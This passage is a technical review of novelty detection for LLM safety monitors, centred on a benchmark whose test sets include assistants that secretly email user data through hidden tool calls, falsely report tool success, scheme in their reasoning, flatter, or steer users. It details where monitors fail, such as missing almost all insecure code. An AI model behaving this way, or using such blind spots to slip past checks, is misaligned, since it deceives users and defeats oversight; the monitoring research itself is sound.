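Ganguly and colleagues built T3 to recognise harmful text from safe examples alone. Four years earlier, Anthropic researchers had tried much the same approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation with a language model, one to get help with ordinary tasks and the other to provoke harmful replies. The researchers used the ordinary conversations as the reference set and measured how far each new prompt's embedding lay from it. With a 52-billion-parameter model, this distance separated the provocations from the ordinary requests with an AUROC of about 0.85.

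The score is a variant of relative Mahalanobis distance that needs no background collection. It subtracts the distance calculated as if the coordinates were uncorrelated from the full Mahalanobis distance, so the result measures unusual combinations of features. In the earlier example with two variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores 1.05 − 2 = −0.95 and the point (1, −1) scores 20 − 2 = 18.

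Bai and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.94 by training a linear classifier on ten examples of harmful prompts, so the method is no longer pure novelty detection. The examples improved detection more than model size did. A model with 13 million parameters scored 0.86 with ten examples, about the same as the 52-billion-parameter model without any.

If a few labelled harms help that much, it makes sense to keep a guard model and use a novelty score only for what its training examples don't cover. Feng and colleagues tested this combination in 2026.

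### A benchmark with deliberately narrow training data

Published guard models are trained on very large safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Any such failure would also soon enter the training data of the next generation of guard models. Feng and colleagues avoid both problems by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset and testing them on failures excluded from it. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

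The guard models learn from about 85,000 conversations. The prompts come from Anthropic's preference data. One language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and another rated the harm to produce the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Four of the seven unfamiliar test sets have unfamiliar prompts:

- Jailbreaks include the request in cipher about an aeroplane's navigation system.
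- In the "missing tools" set, the assistant claims success after a tool has failed, as in the playlist example, or pretends to have a tool that it lacks.
- In the "hidden tool calls" set, the assistant secretly does something the user never asked for. In one conversation, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emails the user's profile and conversation log to someone before answering.
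- The insecure code set contains programs with security holes, such as one that pastes part of a web address straight into a database command.

The other three sets pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies. In the scheming set, the assistant uses its visible reasoning to lay out a hidden plan to harm the user. The sycophancy set contains extreme flattery, like the reply about spark plugs. In the "controlling" set, the assistant subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour.

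Feng and colleagues checked whether the failures were absent from the training data by having a language model search a sample of it for each one. The language model flagged matches in 0.3% to 2.9% of conversations for six of the sets and in 7.8% for controlling. They attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. But the guard model also detected a far larger share of the controlling conversations than of any other unfamiliar set, so this failure may be less new than the rest.

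### Adding the two scores

The combined score is a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_OOD(x).

The weight λ is necessary because the two scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances here are typically between 50 and 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues pick the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. They do not tune λ on the unfamiliar failures, because that would defeat the purpose of the test.

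Suppose every familiar safe conversation has a guard score of −5 and a distance between 50 and 70, and the threshold is the highest combined score among them. With λ at 0.1, the threshold is −5 + 7 = 2. A harmful conversation of a familiar kind, with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 55, scores 1 + 5.5 = 6.5, well above the threshold. With λ at 0.5, the threshold rises to −5 + 35 = 30 and the same conversation scores 1 + 27.5 = 28.5, so it is missed and the rule would exclude this λ.

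An unfamiliar failure that the guard model also scores at −5, but with a distance of 90, gets a total of 4 when λ is 0.1, so the system flags it. If the guard model had been more confident and scored it at −8, the total would be 1 and the failure would pass. Feng and colleagues say the aim is to flag a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but a sum does not quite do that, because a confidently wrong guard model can cancel out a high novelty score. Guard models are most likely to make such mistakes on unfamiliar text.

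They tried two novelty scores. One is the perplexity of the conversation under a separate language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations on the conversation from its activations on those safe conversations. To combine the scores, they put them on a common scale and averaged them.

They also tested an ensemble of five guard models that uses the highest of their five scores, on the theory that the scores will differ on unfamiliar text and at least one will be high.

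### Recall on familiar and unfamiliar harm

These are the shares of bad conversations caught by guard models built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations. The last row is calculated from the seven rows for unfamiliar failures:

| Test set | Guard alone | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
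| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
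| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without familiar harm | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages include the familiar harm, which makes the monitors look better at catching new failures than they are. The rule for choosing λ also prevents the result for the familiar harm from falling, so that result provides little evidence about the value of a novelty score. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, adding both scores raised recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain of about 8 points is slightly larger than the published 7, but even the best combination missed about 61% of the new failures.

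The size of the gain depends on how many false alarms a developer accepts. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both scores raised the average, calculated as in the published results, only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. The test has 2,160 familiar safe conversations, so about 22 lie above the threshold at 1% and about 11 at 0.5%. A few odd conversations could therefore move either threshold noticeably.

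The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members' scores were highly correlated. Taking the highest of five scores also raises the scores of safe conversations, which raises the threshold. Taking the maximum therefore helps only if the members disagree more about unfamiliar failures than about familiar safe text. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the ensemble did slightly better than the single model (33.5% against 32.0%).

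Feng and colleagues also gave instruction-following models a written set of principles and asked them to rate each conversation from 0 to 100. The Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters had an average recall of 18.2%, and the other five models had a recall of 0%. Some safe conversations received very low ratings, so the threshold had to be extreme. Asking the 9-billion-parameter model how uncertain it was worked better as a supplement, and adding its answer to the guard model's score gave an average recall of 41.2%.

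Most of the benefit of the Mahalanobis distance came from using the guard model's activations at the last token, from which the guard model also computes its verdict. This embedding gave the 44.8% average. Averaging the activations over all tokens gave 39.3%, and using the last token of the original pretrained model gave 39.4%, both barely above the guard model alone.

### Insecure code and false claims about tools

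Every combination in the table caught fewer than 10% of the conversations in each of the two tool sets and the insecure code set. Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a few strange tokens barely affect it. It is less clear why the Mahalanobis distance helped so little with insecure code, since programs look nothing like the chat conversations in the training data.

Feng and colleagues plotted the guard model's activations for 200 conversations from each test set, this time using Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay close to that line, and the insecure code and tool conversations lay farther away. Adding the Mahalanobis distance produced the largest relative gains in recall on the sets farthest from the line.

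However, those relative gains start from almost nothing. Recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. The plots therefore help explain which sets the distance score affects, but not why nearly all the insecure code still went undetected. This may be partly because the plots show only a few directions, while the Mahalanobis distance uses all of them and gives less weight to those in which familiar conversations vary a lot.

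Feng and colleagues suggest a more general reason, that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter for its training. Learning to judge chat replies did not require a guard model to distinguish safe from unsafe database commands. The image classifier that Li and colleagues tested on dogs had the same problem. They add that usually only a few of a model's features help separate the unfamiliar data, and that nobody can tell which ones without seeing such data. The best way to measure distance therefore also depends on what the detector is supposed to find.

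### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Adding the Mahalanobis distance caused many false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations. Adding perplexity or the prompted model's uncertainty caused fewer, but also improved recall less. Perplexity alone led the system to flag 10.9% of these conversations, and uncertainty alone led it to flag 1.1%. Adding perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance together led it to flag 97.8% of them.

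The same system that flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili caught only 1.8% of the insecure programs.

Feng and colleagues reply that a developer can check such flags and add the harmless conversations to the reference set. When they added 20 Swahili conversations, the share of false alarms fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the bad conversations stayed at 44.8%.

Twenty examples among tens of thousands can make such a difference because they lie far enough out to raise the variance, and the formula divides by the variance. Suppose there are 40,000 reference conversations, and translation into Swahili moves a conversation by 100 standard deviations in one direction. That adds 100² = 10,000 to its squared distance. The 20 new conversations make up only 0.05% of the reference set, but they raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1 + 0.0005 × 10,000 = 6. The same shift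 now adds only about 10,000 / 6 ≈ 1,700.

The wider variance applies to all Swahili text, including harmful replies. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it cannot be used to measure how many the system would catch before or after the change. The guard model flagged none of the safe ones, but that could be because it classifies Swahili accurately or because it passes any text it cannot interpret. In the second case, adding the 20 examples would remove the main protection against harmful replies in Swahili. A developer should add some unsafe Swahili conversations to the test before accepting the change.

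### When the next harmless novelty is unknown

Adding Swahili to the reference set also helps only after someone has noticed the false alarms. Until then, the system would block nearly every Swahili conversation or send it for review. There is no reason to expect the addition to reduce false alarms on legal contracts or chess notation, which may differ from the reference set in other directions.

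Later evidence supports this. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector only to safe text, using the activations of six language models at the end of their own responses. They then tested it on two kinds of harmless text they had left out, everyday sentences to complete and the helpful part of Anthropic's preference data. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of this new text, depending on the model.

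Their detector sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and measures a new text's distance from the centre of the nearest one. To reduce the false alarms, they replaced the distance s with

g = a_c × s + b_c,

where each cluster c has its own numbers a_c and b_c. The numbers have to differ between clusters because a single pair with a positive a would leave the ranking of texts unchanged. They fitted them to labelled examples, using 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the two new kinds of harmless text. That cut the share of the new harmless text flagged to at most 4.1%.

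The correction worked because the unsafe texts and the new harmless texts mostly fell in different clusters. Half of the unsafe texts lay in 2 to 9 clusters, and half of the new harmless texts lay in 1 to 3 others. Lowering the scores in the harmless clusters therefore had little effect on most of the unsafe texts.

This is stronger evidence than the Swahili test that a small labelled sample can remove false alarms without hiding known harms. However, the 1% sample contained roughly 3,100 unsafe texts and 540 harmless ones, and the harmless texts came from the same two sources as the test. Chen and colleagues did not try the corrected detector on a third source. If texts from a new source fell in clusters with few labelled examples, the correction in those clusters would stay close to a single setting shared by all clusters, and a shared setting cannot change the ranking.

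They advise against using such detectors in place of supervised ones. Their main concern is that an operator who receives too many false alarms will raise the threshold and miss more harmful text. On familiar safe text and known kinds of harm, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91 across their six models, while a simple classifier trained on labelled harms scored 0.97 to 0.99.

### A guard model 20 times larger

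A developer who wants better recall could also use the extra computation to run a larger guard model. Feng and colleagues report that adding novelty scores improved recall more than making the guard model 20 times larger. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and both novelty scores had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version without novelty scores.

Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the figures are 29.9% and 28.5%. The small system uses two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one to judge the conversation and one to compute its perplexity, but it still takes much less compute to run than the large one. It did better on scheming (43.3% against 24.8%), while the large system did better on controlling (86.3% against 74.2%). The large system also caught more of the familiar harm, which is probably most of what a deployed guard model handles.

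The result does not hold for Gemma 2. The 2-billion-parameter model with both scores averaged 34.8% recall, below the 38.8% of the 9-billion-parameter guard model alone. At 27 billion parameters, adding both scores raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%, while adding just the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 43.0%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model with unsuitable settings. Novelty scores raised average recall at every size in both families, but treating them as a general substitute for a larger model would be unwise.

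### More varied training data

Deployed guard models are trained on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains. If this broader training helps them recognise harms absent from their training data, a novelty score may add little. To test this, Feng and colleagues added the failure sets to the guard model's training data.

They compared two ways of using the other six sets when testing on the seventh. In one, they trained six guard models, each with one extra set, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the other, they trained a single guard model on all six extra sets. Both can benefit from similarities between sets, such as the two kinds of tool deception, so they attribute any advantage of the single model to variety itself. These are the results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, next to the original guard model with both novelty scores:

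| Test set | Original guard + both novelty scores | Any of six guards, one extra set each | One guard, six extra sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
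| Average | 39.2% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The single model was much better on scheming and hidden tool calls and about the same or worse on most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with only some kinds of failure and that developers should not rely on it alone.

The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Each of the six guard models has a 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single model flags 1%. A fair comparison would raise the six thresholds until the group flagged 1% in total, which would lower its recall.

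The table also shows that, on average, the more varied training data helped more than the novelty scores for all six models tested, though the paper does not discuss this comparison. For this model, almost all of the advantage comes from the tool sets and scheming. The novelty scores were better on jailbreaks, which is some evidence that they remain useful when the training data contains no similar harm. Neither approach worked on insecure code.

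A developer can use a guard model and a novelty detector together. Feng and colleagues do not report the experiment most relevant to a deployed system, which would add novelty scores to the guard model trained on all six extra sets. Their gain of 7 or 8 points comes from guard models with deliberately narrow training, so a well-trained guard model could gain less.

Labels can also be used to predict when the guard model is wrong. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) use a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to conflict with the developer's policy, and reverse the verdicts that are probably wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this recovered up to 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed. The method follows Guérin and colleagues' advice to look for the classifier's errors instead of novelty.

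In one test, the method also detected all ten simulated attack campaigns, each based on a category of harm left out of the method's training. But detecting a campaign means noticing a change across many conversations, which is easier than recognising a single bad conversation.

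## Long outputs: diluted signals, false alarms and misleading length differences

A long output gives a detector more evidence than a short one, but a few bad tokens make up a smaller share of it. Perplexity and most of the distance scores average over tokens, so whether length helps them depends on how much of the text is unusual.

### How length changes an average

Suppose each token has its own OOD score, such as its negative log-probability. In a normal output, these scores vary around a common mean with standard deviation s. In a bad output of T tokens, k of the tokens score higher by d on average. Averaging spreads the extra k × d over all T tokens, so the output's score rises by kd/T. It also reduces the noise from s to s/√T. Measured in units of that noise, the gap between bad and normal outputs is

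(kd/T) / (s/√T) = kd / (s√T).

If the averages follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(gap/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d = 2 and s = 3, this gives:

| Length | Unusual tokens | Gap | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 10 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 100 | 2.11 | 0.93 | 41% |

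A longer output is harder to detect than a shorter one with the same number of unusual tokens, but easier if the proportion of unusual tokens is the same. For detection to stay equally easy, the number of unusual tokens has to grow with the square root of the length. For example, a 1,000-token output needs about 32 unusual tokens to be as easy to detect as a 100-token output with 10.

Length helps when the task is to identify the author of a whole text, because the difference between sources runs through all of it. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) test whether a particular language model wrote a text. They prove that both false and missed attributions become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer, provided the alternative source is different enough. The formula also gives lower error rates for longer texts. If a tenth of the tokens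 are unusual and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, each error rate is 14.6% at 1,000 tokens and 1.8% at 4,000.

The false playlist report is closer to the unfavourable case. Feng and colleagues looked at the perplexity of individual tokens in example conversations. In sycophantic replies, many tokens belonged to the flattery and had high perplexity, which raised the average. When an assistant lied about a tool, only a small share of the tokens was unusual, and the rest of the conversation diluted their effect on the average. This fits the main results, where adding perplexity helped the guard model detect sycophancy but not either kind of tool deception.

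Based on the formula, averaging over only the assistant's last reply should be a simple improvement. If that reply has 100 tokens and contains all 10 unusual ones, the gap rises from 0.21 for the whole 1,000-token conversation to 0.67. The language model still has to process the earlier messages, because a claim of success is strange only after an error.

Dilution may not be the only problem. "Added successfully" is a stock phrase, and a language model trained on many successful tool calls might assign it a fairly high probability even after an error message. In that case d is close to zero, and no way of combining the token scores will help.

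### When token scores rise and fall together

The formula assumes that the noise in one token's score is independent of the noise in the others. Real texts differ in how predictable they are overall, so the scores in a plain text tend to be low together and those in a technical text high together. If any two tokens in a text have scores with correlation ρ, the noise in the average is

s × √( 1/T + (1 − 1/T) × ρ ).

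This never falls below s√ρ, however long the text. A correlation of only 0.01 removes most of the benefit of length. With a tenth of the tokens unusual, the gap at 1,000 tokens is 0.64 instead of 2.11, and it can't exceed 0.67 at any length. With 10 unusual tokens, the gap at 1,000 tokens is 0.06 instead of 0.21. The simple formula therefore overstates the gap for long outputs in both cases.

Radvand and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing each token's negative log-probability with the value expected at that point in the text. After "Mr", any particular surname is improbable, so its negative log-probability is high, but the expected value is high too and the difference may be small. For text that the model wrote, each difference has an expected value of zero whatever came before, so the average difference approaches zero over a long text even though the tokens depend on one another.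 This holds only when the comparison uses the probabilities that generated the normal text. A developer has those for a policy's own outputs, but not for a reference set that people wrote.

### Flagging the strangest token

A detector can avoid dilution by using the highest token score in the output, or by flagging the output if any token exceeds a threshold. BSPO's test for unsupported tokens works in this way. The cost is more false alarms on long outputs. If each normal token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance that a normal output of 500 tokens triggers the flag is

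1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

If a detector flags an output whenever it flags any token, and each normal token independently has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, the chance of flagging a normal output is 10% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000. To flag only 1% of normal 500-token outputs, the developer has to reduce the rate per token to about 0.002%.

For bell-shaped noise, that means raising the threshold from 3.1 to 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, which still works if the bad token is extreme enough. Suppose one token in 500 is shifted by six standard deviations. The stricter threshold catches about 97% of such outputs, while a threshold on the average, also set for 1% false positives, catches about 2%. But the stricter threshold would almost never catch the ten mildly unusual tokens in the table, because each is shifted by only two-thirds of a standard deviation.

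Using the last token's embedding also avoids averaging, but it works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that token. That seems more likely for a guard model, which computes its verdict there, than for a model trained only to predict the next word.

### Combining sentences

A detector can score each sentence and then combine the scores, which is a compromise between averaging over all tokens and relying on one. Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, do this to find sentences that a person has changed in a machine-written article. Their reference set is machine-written text, so human sentences are the anomalies. They point out that telling two authors apart over a whole document is much easier than finding a few edits.

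For each sentence, they compute the average negative log-probability and convert it to a p-value, the share of the model's own sentences that score at least as high. They then sort the n p-values from smallest to largest and calculate the Higher Criticism statistic:

HC = max over j of √n × ( j/n − p_(j) ) / √( (j/n) × (1 − j/n) ).

Here p_(j) is the jth smallest p-value, and j covers the smallest quarter of the p-values. In a normal document, the fifth smallest of 100 p-values should be about 0.05, which makes the term for j = 5 about 0. If it is 0.005 instead, the term is 2.07. A rule that flags a document for one extreme sentence would need a cut-off of about 0.0005 to keep false alarms at 5% of documents, so it could miss all five sentences. Yet five or more p-values of 0.005 or less would occur by chance in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 normal documents, if the sentences were independent.

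Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting the threshold on complete normal documents, because neighbouring sentences are not independent. They say Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, is a better choice when edits are faint but common. Higher Criticism also identifies the sentences that contributed most to its score, so a reviewer need not read the whole output.

This reduces dilution but doesn't remove it. Suppose the 10 unusual tokens from the earlier example all fall in one 25-token sentence. The gap for that sentence is 1.33, compared with 0.21 for the whole output. But about one normal sentence in eleven scores that high, so an output of 40 sentences would have three or four of them even without any unusual tokens. The method therefore works only if several sentences are affected or one has a much stronger signal.

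### Attention pooling in place of an average

Averaging can also destroy information when the unusual tokens are not rare. Hofmann and colleagues show this with a toy example in which each text has two tokens, each with two coordinates. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both averages are near (0, 0), so no distance computed from the average can separate the two kinds of text.

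Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, in which some tokens count for more than others. For a learned vector w and token vectors z_1 to z_T, the weight of token t is

a_t = exp(β × w·z_t) / Σ exp(β × w·z_u),

where the sum runs over all the tokens u in the text. The pooled value of the text is

h = Σ a_t × (w·z_t).

AP-OOD calculates the same value for the whole reference set, treating all its tokens as one long text, and takes the squared difference. It repeats this for many learned vectors and adds up the results:

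d² = Σ ( h_j(text) − h_j(reference) )².

In the toy example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The tokens of a familiar text have products of 2 and −2 with w, and weights of 0.982 and 0.018, so h is about 1.93. The reference set gives the same value, and the distance is 0. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a product of 0, so h is 0 and the squared distance is about 3.7. (Hofmann and colleagues used a slightly different weighting in their own toy experiment, because it works better in two dimensions.)

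The parameter β moves the rule between the two already described. At β = 0, all tokens have equal weight, and the formula can reproduce the Mahalanobis distance if there are as many learned vectors as coordinates. As β grows, h approaches the largest product in the text. Training adjusts the vectors so that familiar texts score low. Setting every vector to zero would achieve that trivially, so the loss also rewards longer vectors.

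Fitting the Mahalanobis distance to individual tokens and then averaging the distances is a simpler change that would also solve the toy problem. The familiar tokens have a variance of 2.01 along one diagonal and 0.01 across it, so a token at (1, 1) scores about 1 and a token at (−1, 1) scores 200. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging token distances predicted wrong answers better than averaging embeddings did, but Hofmann and colleagues did not include this method in their comparisons.

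### Results on summaries and translations

Hofmann and colleagues used the same kind of BBC summariser as Ren and colleagues, and trained AP-OOD on 100,000 familiar examples. They compared it with several methods, including Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to map the averaged embeddings of familiar texts into as small a sphere as possible, then uses distance from the sphere's centre as the OOD score. The table gives averages over four unfamiliar datasets. "Accepted" is the share of unfamiliar texts that pass when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones.

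| Score | AUROC, articles | Accepted, articles | AUROC, summaries | Accepted, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | – | 0.638 | 63.21% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.884 | 39.69% | 0.860 | 41.51% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.804 | 60.56% | 0.885 | 38.98% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.916 | 27.84% | 0.883 | 32.33% |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 4.67% | 0.964 | 16.26% |

The improvement was largest on CNN/DailyMail articles, where the share accepted fell from 74.2% with Deep SVDD to 12.9% with AP-OOD. AP-OOD did worse than Deep SVDD on summaries of Newsroom articles, accepting 28.2% compared with 20.7%. The abstract of the conference version gives the main result for articles as a fall from 27.77% to 5.91%, so the exact figure depends on the settings.

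Setting β to 0 tests the pooling more directly. Changing β from 0.5 to 0 raised the share accepted from 5.9% to 58.6% for articles and from 16.6% to 59.5% for summaries. This version also did worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, probably because it measured distance in fewer directions, so averaging does not explain the whole difference.

The results also suggest that averaged embeddings keep most of the information needed here. The plain classifier on averaged embeddings, trained with 10,000 web pages as unfamiliar examples, accepted only 1.92% of the unfamiliar summaries. AP-OOD accepted 0.73% with the same examples. Training on unfamiliar examples therefore helped more than changing the pooling. Even the AP-OOD version trained only on familiar text relied partly on web pages, because Hofmann and colleagues used them to choose β and the number of learned vectors.

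AP-OOD had a much smaller advantage on translations. It accepted 70.4% of the unfamiliar outputs, compared with 77.1% for perplexity, the best of the older methods on that measure. Translated sentences are short, so averaging may lose less information, but the translator and datasets were also different. In a test with Pythia, a small general-purpose language model, AP-OOD averaged an AUROC of 0.867 on unfamiliar inputs, compared with 0.776 for perplexity. On posts from the forum 4chan, its AUROC was 0.880, yet it accepted 88% of them at the usual threshold.

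These results don't show that AP-OOD can find a few bad tokens in a long output, because the summariser's outputs are typically one sentence long. Hofmann and colleagues also inspected the attention weights for one summary from each unfamiliar dataset, and found it hard to trace the unfamiliarity to any small group of tokens. AP-OOD probably helps with a different problem from dilution, which is that patterns across many tokens can cancel out in an average, as in the toy example.

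### Two results for one distance score

The same experiments produced the conflicting AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on CNN/DailyMail summaries, 0.627 compared with the 0.944 that Ren and colleagues reported. The difference seems specific to that score, because the two papers report similar results for perplexity and for the Mahalanobis distance of the articles (0.690 and 0.651). The summariser and the data are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

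The most likely cause is the reference set. Ren and colleagues calculated the mean and covariance from summaries that people wrote, while Hofmann and colleagues used summaries that the model generated for the training articles. Human summaries never include the model's own failures, such as a stock sentence about copyright, so those failures lie far from the human reference set. The generated summaries may contain a few of them.

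Even a few such outputs in the reference set noticeably raise the variance in their direction, as the 20 Swahili conversations did in the guard-model experiment. If a stock sentence moves a summary 20 standard deviations and 1% of the reference summaries contain it, the sentence adds about 80 to the squared distance instead of 400.

Neither paper tests this explanation. Ren and colleagues also used 10,000 reference examples instead of 100,000, and the papers differ much less on the other three datasets. Scoring one set of generated summaries against both kinds of reference set would show whether the explanation is right. If it is, a developer who wants to catch a model's habitual failures should keep that model's unchecked outputs out of the reference set.

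### Length as a false clue

Length can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 80% of spam messages are long and 80% of normal messages are short. A detector that only separates long messages from short ones has an AUROC of 0.80, but among messages of similar length its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

A score can depend on length even if nobody designed it to, because averages over short texts are noisier. In the earlier example, token scores have a standard deviation of 3. If a developer sets the threshold so that 1% of normal 1,000-token outputs exceed it, about 23% of normal 100-token outputs will exceed it too. A threshold set the same way on 100-token outputs would be too high for longer ones. It would miss practically every 1,000-token output in which a tenth of the tokens are unusual, while a threshold set for that length would catch 41% of them.

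Distances between averaged embeddings behave similarly. Suppose the reference texts have 500 tokens each and the embeddings have 128 dimensions, so the average squared distance of a normal text is 128. If tokens were independent and all texts had the same expected embedding, a normal 50-token text would have an average squared distance of 1,280, and a 5,000-token text about 13. Real texts also differ in topic, and these differences don't average out, so the effect should be smaller. AP-OOD may also have a length bias, since the largest product in a text tends to be higher when there are more tokens.

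One remedy is to compare each text with reference texts of the same length. Kashtan and Kipnis do this for sentences. Later tokens in a sentence are easier to predict, so the average negative log-probability falls as sentences get longer. They leave out sentences of about 10 tokens or fewer, where their test is ineffective, and use only the first 50 tokens of very long ones.

Another is to match lengths in the test data. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, sorts inputs into groups by length and draws equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar examples from each group. The model was Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and no input was longer than 512 tokens. These are the AUROCs before and after matching on two of the four datasets:

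| Score | Jailbreaks | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| D²HScore, adapted | 0.836, then 0.455 | 0.919, then 0.530 |
| CED, adapted | 0.839, then 0.626 | 0.890, then 0.828 |
| TV-Score, adapted | 0.300, then 0.533 | 0.528, then 0.805 |
| Trajectory distance | 0.765, then 0.850 | 0.828, then 0.848 |

D²HScore measures how widely a model's internal vectors spread and how they drift from layer to layer. CED compares distances between embeddings, and TV-Score measures how unevenly the distance from familiar text changes between layers. The trajectory distance is a Mahalanobis distance on nine features that describe how the model's internal vectors change across layers.

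After outputs were matched for length, the adapted D²HScore was barely better than guessing on spam and slightly worse on jailbreaks, but the adapted TV-Score improved greatly. Length differences can therefore create a false signal or hide a useful one.

These figures come from a different population than the original one. For the trajectory distance, matching kept only 30% of the usable spam data, and the messages it removed may have differed in more than length. Saghir also adapted D²HScore and TV-Score to work on inputs, although they were designed for text that a model is generating. The results are therefore stronger evidence that tests can mislead when they ignore length than evidence about how well the original methods work.

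### A distant group that ranks as normal

Even after length matching, the trajectory distance tended to rank hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.444 on held-out hate speech. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine features scored 0.644. The distance also tended to rank toxic messages to a chatbot as more normal, scoring 0.457 against the classifier's 0.656. The classifier scored above chance (0.5) on both datasets, so the features contained some information about toxicity.

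Saghir explains this by splitting the average squared distance of a group into two parts. Let μ be the mean of the reference set and P the inverse of its covariance, with a small adjustment for stability. If a group of texts has mean ν and covariance C, then

average squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC).

The first part is the distance from the reference mean to the centre of the group. The second measures how widely the group spreads around its own centre (tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix). An unfamiliar group with a more distant centre can still have a smaller average distance if its members lie close together.

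For example, suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in familiar text, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5 in unfamiliar text. The average squared distance from 0 is 0 + 1 = 1 for familiar text and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for unfamiliar text. Ranking texts by distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.41. Ranking them by the feature itself gives 0.67, because unfamiliar texts tend to have higher values.

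Hate speech followed this pattern. Its centre was farther away than that of ordinary tweets, which added 0.38 to the average squared distance, but its tighter spread subtracted 2.08. Spam had both a farther centre and a wider spread than normal messages, and the distance ranked most messages correctly.

To test the role of spread, Saghir moved the features of the unfamiliar texts towards or away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the familiar texts. The AUROC for hate speech rose from 0.444 to 0.545, similar to the rise from 0.41 to 0.54 in the example. For spam it fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because the wide spread had been helping detection. This adjustment can diagnose the problem but not fix it, since it requires labels for the texts under test and may create features that no real text would have.

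The reversal recurred on two new datasets for which Saghir had fixed the method in advance, with an AUROC of 0.467 on toxic online comments and 0.435 on ironic tweets. But of ten other evaluations, five showed detection better than guessing and five were inconclusive. The reversal therefore depends on the comparison, and a developer can't correct it by always flipping the score. Choosing the direction with labelled examples raised the average AUROC over the four original datasets only from 0.575 to 0.625.

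In T3's tests, the Mahalanobis distance tended to rank AdvBench's harmful instructions as more normal than safe text. Tight clustering may also explain this result, since the instructions are uniform, but nobody has checked whether spread or length was responsible.

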